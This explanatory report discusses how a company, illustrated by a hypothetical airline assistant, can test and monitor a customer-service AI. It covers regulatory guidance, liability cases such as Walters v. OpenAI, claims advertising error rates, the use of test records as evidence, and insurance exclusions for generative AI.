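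Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, including whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable and whether people can understand it. A company that only counts incorrect responses will miss problems in the other categories. For example, customers may misread a correct refund answer because it has too many conditions, but reviewers will still mark it as correct.

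### From a complaint to a new test

Complaints reveal failures that the airline's own checks missed, if they reach someone who can act on them. Google sent the Munich publishers from an email address to an online form before anyone dealt with their complaint. The airline should accept complaints through any channel, including the assistant itself, and from people who are not customers, such as a travel agent the assistant has accused of fraud.

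Suppose the airline has not yet moved its refund answers to fixed code, and a customer complains about the answer "48 hours". The complaints manager first retrieves the conversation. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording each run's input, versions, settings, steps and check results to explain why the system accepted a result, since running the model again may produce a different one. In this case, the record shows that the assistant had read last year's fare rules.

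Engineers then temporarily block "48 hours" in refund answers, remove the outdated document and search the saved conversations for the same error. They find 2,500 cases in the past month. The airline can write to the customers who cancelled late and warn those who still have time. With 100 customers a month losing $400 each, every day of delay adds about $1,300 in possible claims.

Finally, the manager adds the question to the release test in several wordings. If the test contains only the complainant's exact words, the engineers may fix the response to that wording and miss the same error in others. The new questions should stay in the test permanently, because another document or a new model could bring the error back. The manager closes the complaint only after the corrected assistant has passed the new questions.

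### Retesting after a change

Small changes can have unintended effects. Goh and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data made a model less safe, and other work in which adding document search or slightly changing the system prompt did the same. The airline should therefore repeat the whole release test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. When it replaces a single document, it can repeat only the questions that depend on that document and a random selection of the others.

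If a new fare rule takes effect at midnight, the code, the documents, the website and the expected answers in the test all have to change together. Otherwise the assistant may contradict the website, even though each was correct when it was written.

The airline can also give a new version to a few customers first. The assistant sends about 100,000 responses in three days, so a new version with a 2% failure rate would produce about 2,000 incorrect responses if released to everyone, but about 100 if released to 5% of customers. The release manager needs a working copy of the old version and the authority to end the trial. A company that rents its model should request a version that won't change, if the provider offers one, and repeat a short test every day in case something changes without notice.

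### What NIST, ISO and bank supervisors ask for

Much of this routine also appears in official guidance, though none of the main documents sets a maximum failure rate. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists suggested actions. *Manage 4*, a part of the profile copied online by myctrl.tools, has 16 entries on monitoring and improvement after release. They include working with outside researchers, measuring how users feel about the output and finding cases where the model fails. The website calls these entries requirements, but they are voluntary. The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues surveys unsolved problems and adds no new duties.

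ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is more formal because an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The company has to decide what it will measure, how and when, keep evidence of the results, audit itself regularly and correct what it finds. The standard's annex lists controls for testing a system, monitoring it, keeping logs and letting people report harm, and a company can leave one out if it justifies the omission. A certificate therefore shows that the airline has a procedure for finding wrong refund answers, but not that wrong answers are rare.

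In April 2026, three American federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which banks had long used for testing credit and fraud models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains that the new guidance covers testing before use and monitoring afterwards but excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank had an assistant like the airline's, in which a model handles the wording and fixed code supplies the fees, the guidance might cover neither part. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI is still subject to the general expectations for how banks manage risk.

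In November, OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI, including its use in customer service. Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the consequences of a failure rather than how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, the airline should test its assistant more strictly once it can issue refunds as well as explain them.

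The OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also suggests reassessing a system after important changes and reporting incidents and compensation to management. None of this is compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework, although a bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare for it. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, received similar material from their umbrella group in September. It contains questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook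 for inspecting AI*, 2026).

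## Whether testing lowers a company's liability

A company that tests its assistant well should send fewer bad responses and therefore face fewer claims. Many companies also hope that the tests will protect them in court when a bad response gets through anyway. That argument has four premises:

1. A company is liable only if it was at fault, usually by being careless.
2. Courts accept testing as evidence of care.
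3. The company's tests covered the kind of response in dispute.
4. The test records help the company more than they hurt it.

If one of these is false in a particular case, the tests may be no defence, even though they prevented many other claims.

### Remedies that do not require fault

The Munich publishers could get their injunction without proving that Google was careless, so excellent testing would not have defeated their claim. Testing matters more after an injunction, because German courts fine a company for repeating the prohibited statement only if it was at fault. A company that tested for the statement and tried to block it has a better excuse than one that did nothing.

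Contracts often work in a similar way. If the hypothetical airline's assistant promises a 48-hour refund period and a customer buys a ticket because of it, the promise may become part of the contract. In most common-law countries, the customer can then demand the refund no matter how careful the airline was. Consumer protection law does not require intent either, although authorities may treat a careful company more leniently.

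### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly includes software, even if customers only use it over the internet. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after December 9, 2026. They don't initially cover an assistant that went live earlier, but they can apply after a substantial modification, such as an update that creates a new danger.

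An airline that puts its own name on an assistant probably counts as the assistant's manufacturer, even if another company built it. An injured passenger could claim full compensation from the airline or from the maker of a defective component, such as the language model. Whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. The airline can't exclude this liability in its terms and conditions.

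The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property (unless the owner uses it exclusively for work), and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Most of the airline's likely failures wouldn't cause any of these harms.

| What happens | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A passenger packs spare lithium batteries on the assistant's advice, and a fire injures someone | Possible |
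| A customer relies on "48 hours" and loses $400 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The assistant tells a wheelchair user to try another airline | No, because discrimination alone does not qualify |
| The assistant wrongly accuses Martin Keller of forgery | Not for the damage to his reputation |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault when the agent injures someone, but not when the agent loses someone's money. Customers can still claim financial losses under national law, where liability often depends on fault.

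Even the battery case is uncertain, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old rules, held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The airline could argue that its assistant's advice is the same kind of information. The passenger could answer that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. The preamble partly supports this, since it holds manufacturers responsible for products they design with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

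If the directive applies, the airline's efforts count for less than they would under negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The airline has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but what the airline itself knew is irrelevant. The airline would struggle to use this defence for a wrong answer that anyone could have found by asking about batteries a hundred times.

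The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about reviving it. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability act, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

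### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Where fault does matter, the most informative American ruling so far is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation on whose board he sat. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link. It first answered that it could not open documents, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl, who had the real complaint, found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

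Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary of the case, the judge gave three grounds, each of which was enough to decide it:

1. The response had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended at a certain date, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors. Riehl also admitted that he knew the accusation was false.
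2. Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice.
3. He could not recover any damages. He conceded that the response had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a claimant can get punitive damages.

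An expert witness, Jules White, provided the evidence of OpenAI's care. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quotes White's report that the company "has gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", including by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then on human feedback. White added that predicting every such error is nearly impossible, and that it is "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the accuracy of responses as the model writes them. Walters did not try to rebut this evidence, and Judge Cason accepted that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors.

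Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce false statements. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care the company took.

The ruling is good news for companies that test, but it supports the second premise only indirectly, because the steps the brief describes are mainly training and warnings, not tests of responses. White's point about monitoring is also much weaker for an airline than for a general chatbot in 2023, because the airline has its own fare rules and can compare a refund answer with them in a fraction of a second. A claimant's own expert would probably point this out.

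The warnings that helped OpenAI may not protect other companies either. OpenAI warned Riehl when he signed up, in its terms of use, and directly below the box where he typed. He had also seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before. Like Moffatt, most customers who ask an airline about its refund period have no such experience and no reason to doubt the answer. Inforrm, a blog on media law, suggests that courts may give less weight to warnings as people come to trust AI more. It adds that a similar claim might also fail in England, but for a different reason. A claimant there has to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

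Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, cautions that the ruling comes from one trial court and rests on unusual facts. The ruling leaves open what happens if many people read a false response, if they believe it, or if the claimant has already told the company about the error.

### Who sets the standard of care

The law professor Eric Goldman agrees with the outcome but worries about how the judge assessed OpenAI's care. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. He also expects expensive disputes over which companies belong to the industry, what their standard is, and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer method that works better.

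AEI, an American think tank, views the ruling more favourably, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and work hard to reduce errors. This is partly true, since a company that wants the same protection has a reason to catch up with the leader, but the leader has little legal reason to improve further.

Goldman's objection is strongest in defamation cases like this one, because Georgia measures a publisher against the usual skill and care of its profession. But in ordinary negligence cases, American courts can find a whole industry careless. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat company was liable for barges lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most of its competitors did not provide radios either.

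The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for how much care is enough. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom put actual numbers into the formula, but it shows why the law doesn't require a company to check everything.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version of the assistant will give the wrong refund period to one customer in twenty, which would cost customers $40,000 a month. The expected loss, P × L, is then $4,000 a month. Asking the refund question 200 times before launch and having someone read the answers would take about three and a half hours and cost roughly $100 at $30 an hour. The test would almost certainly find the error, so skipping it would be careless. Having staff read all 50,000 refund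 answers each month would cost $25,000, far more than the expected loss, so the airline could reasonably decide against it.

### Whether the tests covered the response

A test is useful evidence only if its conditions resemble those that produced the disputed response. If Martin Keller sues the airline over the false accusation, its assistant's correct answers to 1,000 baggage questions will not help its defense much. His lawyer will ask whether anyone tested questions about named people with the same version of the assistant, instructions and documents that produced the accusation.

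Even if the airline had run such a test and found nothing, it couldn't rule out rare failures, but negligence law doesn't require it to. If it had tested 500 questions about travel agents, including people with similar names, corrected the errors it found, and added a check for accusations, it could argue that it acted reasonably even though one accusation got through. That argument would be much weaker if Keller's lawyer could reproduce the error in the first ten attempts.

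### Advertising a test result

A company can also become liable for what it claims about its tests. Workado sold a program that estimated whether a text was written by AI, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on summaries of academic research, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado marketed the program mainly for advertising copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on such texts.

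The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic writing. On other writing, their published results showed a best accuracy of 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy on general writing and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss. This is a little unfair. If both results come from the same test and half the texts were AI-generated, the model must have classified about 96% of the human-written texts correctly, while a coin would get half of them right. But the model missed nearly half of the AI-generated texts, so the advertised figure was badly misleading.

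The FTC approved its final order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may claim that its detectors are effective only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it has to keep that evidence. It also had to notify customers and must file four yearly reports. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

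The announcement doesn't give a corrected rate, so it is unclear whether the company's figure was wrong, or by how much. Like the airline with its toxic responses, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 clean summaries to support its claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million. But someone would have had to check the summaries against the patients' records, and the result would have depended on what counted as "severe".

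The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces did not have to pay a penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its stated rate was accurate. The case therefore doesn't establish that Pieces misled anyone, but it shows that stating a precise failure rate can attract an investigation before anyone reports an injury.

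If the airline advertises that 99% of its assistant's answers are correct, it should be able to show that the test used ordinary customer questions and that the current version still gets the same result. An update that lowers the rate to 97% would make the advertisement false. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that companies will need information about both testing and training to support such claims, although the standard is still developing. The safest course is to publish the definition of an error, the test date and the number of questions along with the percentage, or not to advertise a percentage.

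### Test records as evidence

Even if the airline never publishes its results, a claimant may get them. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. Many European countries are more restrictive, but the Product Liability Directive requires courts to order disclosure if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form the claimant can understand. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets and confidential legal advice.

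If a company refuses to disclose its evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during normal use or didn't comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to keep logs that the law requires can count as such a violation. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. According to the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The company can rebut all these presumptions, but this will be difficult without records.

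The same record can help both sides. Suppose the airline asked its assistant about lithium batteries 500 times before launch and got two dangerous answers. The airline could use the result to show that it took the risk seriously and that the error was rare, while the injured passenger could use it to show that the airline knew about the error and launched anyway. Which argument is more convincing would probably depend on what the airline did next. If it added a fixed answer about batteries and repeated the test, the record would show that it took care.

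Test results also change the result of Hand's formula. Before the test, the airline thought there was a 10% chance of a widespread refund error. If the test finds the error, that probability rises to nearly 100%, and P × L rises from $4,000 to almost $40,000. The airline may now need to take precautions that were optional before, at least until it fixes the fault.

In American defamation cases that require actual malice, a company may even benefit from not knowing about a false statement. OpenAI argued that Walters could not show that any employee had known about the false summary before Riehl saw it. If an internal test had produced the same accusation and nobody had acted on it, Walters could have made a much stronger case. But a company that avoids testing to protect itself takes a considerable risk, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.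 Most private claimants also only have to prove negligence, and a failure to test may be enough for that. Air Canada lost to Moffatt partly because it had not shown that it took reasonable care.

For ordinary claims, the benefits of testing will usually outweigh the risk that the test records help customers win. Suppose that without testing, 100 customers a month would each claim $400 from the airline and half would win, so it would pay $20,000 a month. If testing reduced the number of claims to 20, the airline would pay at most $8,000 a month, even if its records helped every customer win. This could be different for a single large defamation claim, because proof that the company knew about the error might add punitive damages.

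Lawyers commonly advise companies to decide in advance how long they will keep test records, and to stop deleting relevant ones as soon as they expect a lawsuit. If a company keeps deleting them, a court may assume that the missing records were unfavourable. Staff should record what happened and how they fixed it, without guessing about legal consequences. Instead of "This could get us sued," a tester could write "Two of 500 answers recommended checked baggage; fixed answer added on May 4," which is more useful and safer.

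Some companies ask their lawyers to commission sensitive tests so that the results remain confidential. In the United States, this can protect communications made to get legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A release test that engineers would have run anyway is unlikely to be protected. A company also can't normally use favourable tests to prove that it was careful while withholding unfavourable ones on the same subject. If the airline plans to rely on its testing in court, it should assume that the other side will read all of it.

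The public may read it too. In the Walters case, the court sealed parts of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University, which was not a party, asked the judge to open them, and neither Walters nor OpenAI objected. In the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), Judge Cason granted the request because nobody had shown that the harm to privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. An embarrassing test result could therefore damage a company's reputation even if the company wins the case.

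### What insurers cover

A standard American business liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the airline would have to pay for wrong refund answers itself. The airline might expect its insurer to pay if the assistant defamed Martin Keller, but that coverage is becoming less certain.

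In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording that many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) contains the wording of the second, which applies only to defamation. The third applies to separate policies for products and completed operations.

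| Form | Harm that the policy no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a products policy |

None of these exclusions depends on how well the company tested its system. Their broad definition of generative AI, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces, includes any machine-learning model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. If a model misunderstood a customer's question and a hard-coded program then supplied a harmful answer, the insurer could still argue that the harm arose out of generative AI.

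Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal has seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators for permission to use them, and *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. The airline should therefore reread its policy at each renewal, because it could lose its cover for defamation even if its assistant stays the same.

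Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, and testing matters more for these policies. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a system performs substantially worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first because it needs a baseline for comparing later performance.

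Such a policy would cover only losses above the airline's usual level when the policy begins. Suppose 5% of its refund answers are wrong at that point. The airline would still bear the usual $40,000 a month. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the losses would rise to $120,000, and the insurer would pay the additional $80,000. If the insurer expects this to happen in one month out of 50, it needs to charge at least $1,600 a month, plus its costs and a margin for uncertainty.

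Testing more answers can reduce that margin. If the airline shows the insurer 100 refund answers, five of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. With 50 wrong answers out of 1,000, the highest plausible rate is about 6%. The measured rate is 5% in both cases, but the insurer has less reason to charge extra in the second.
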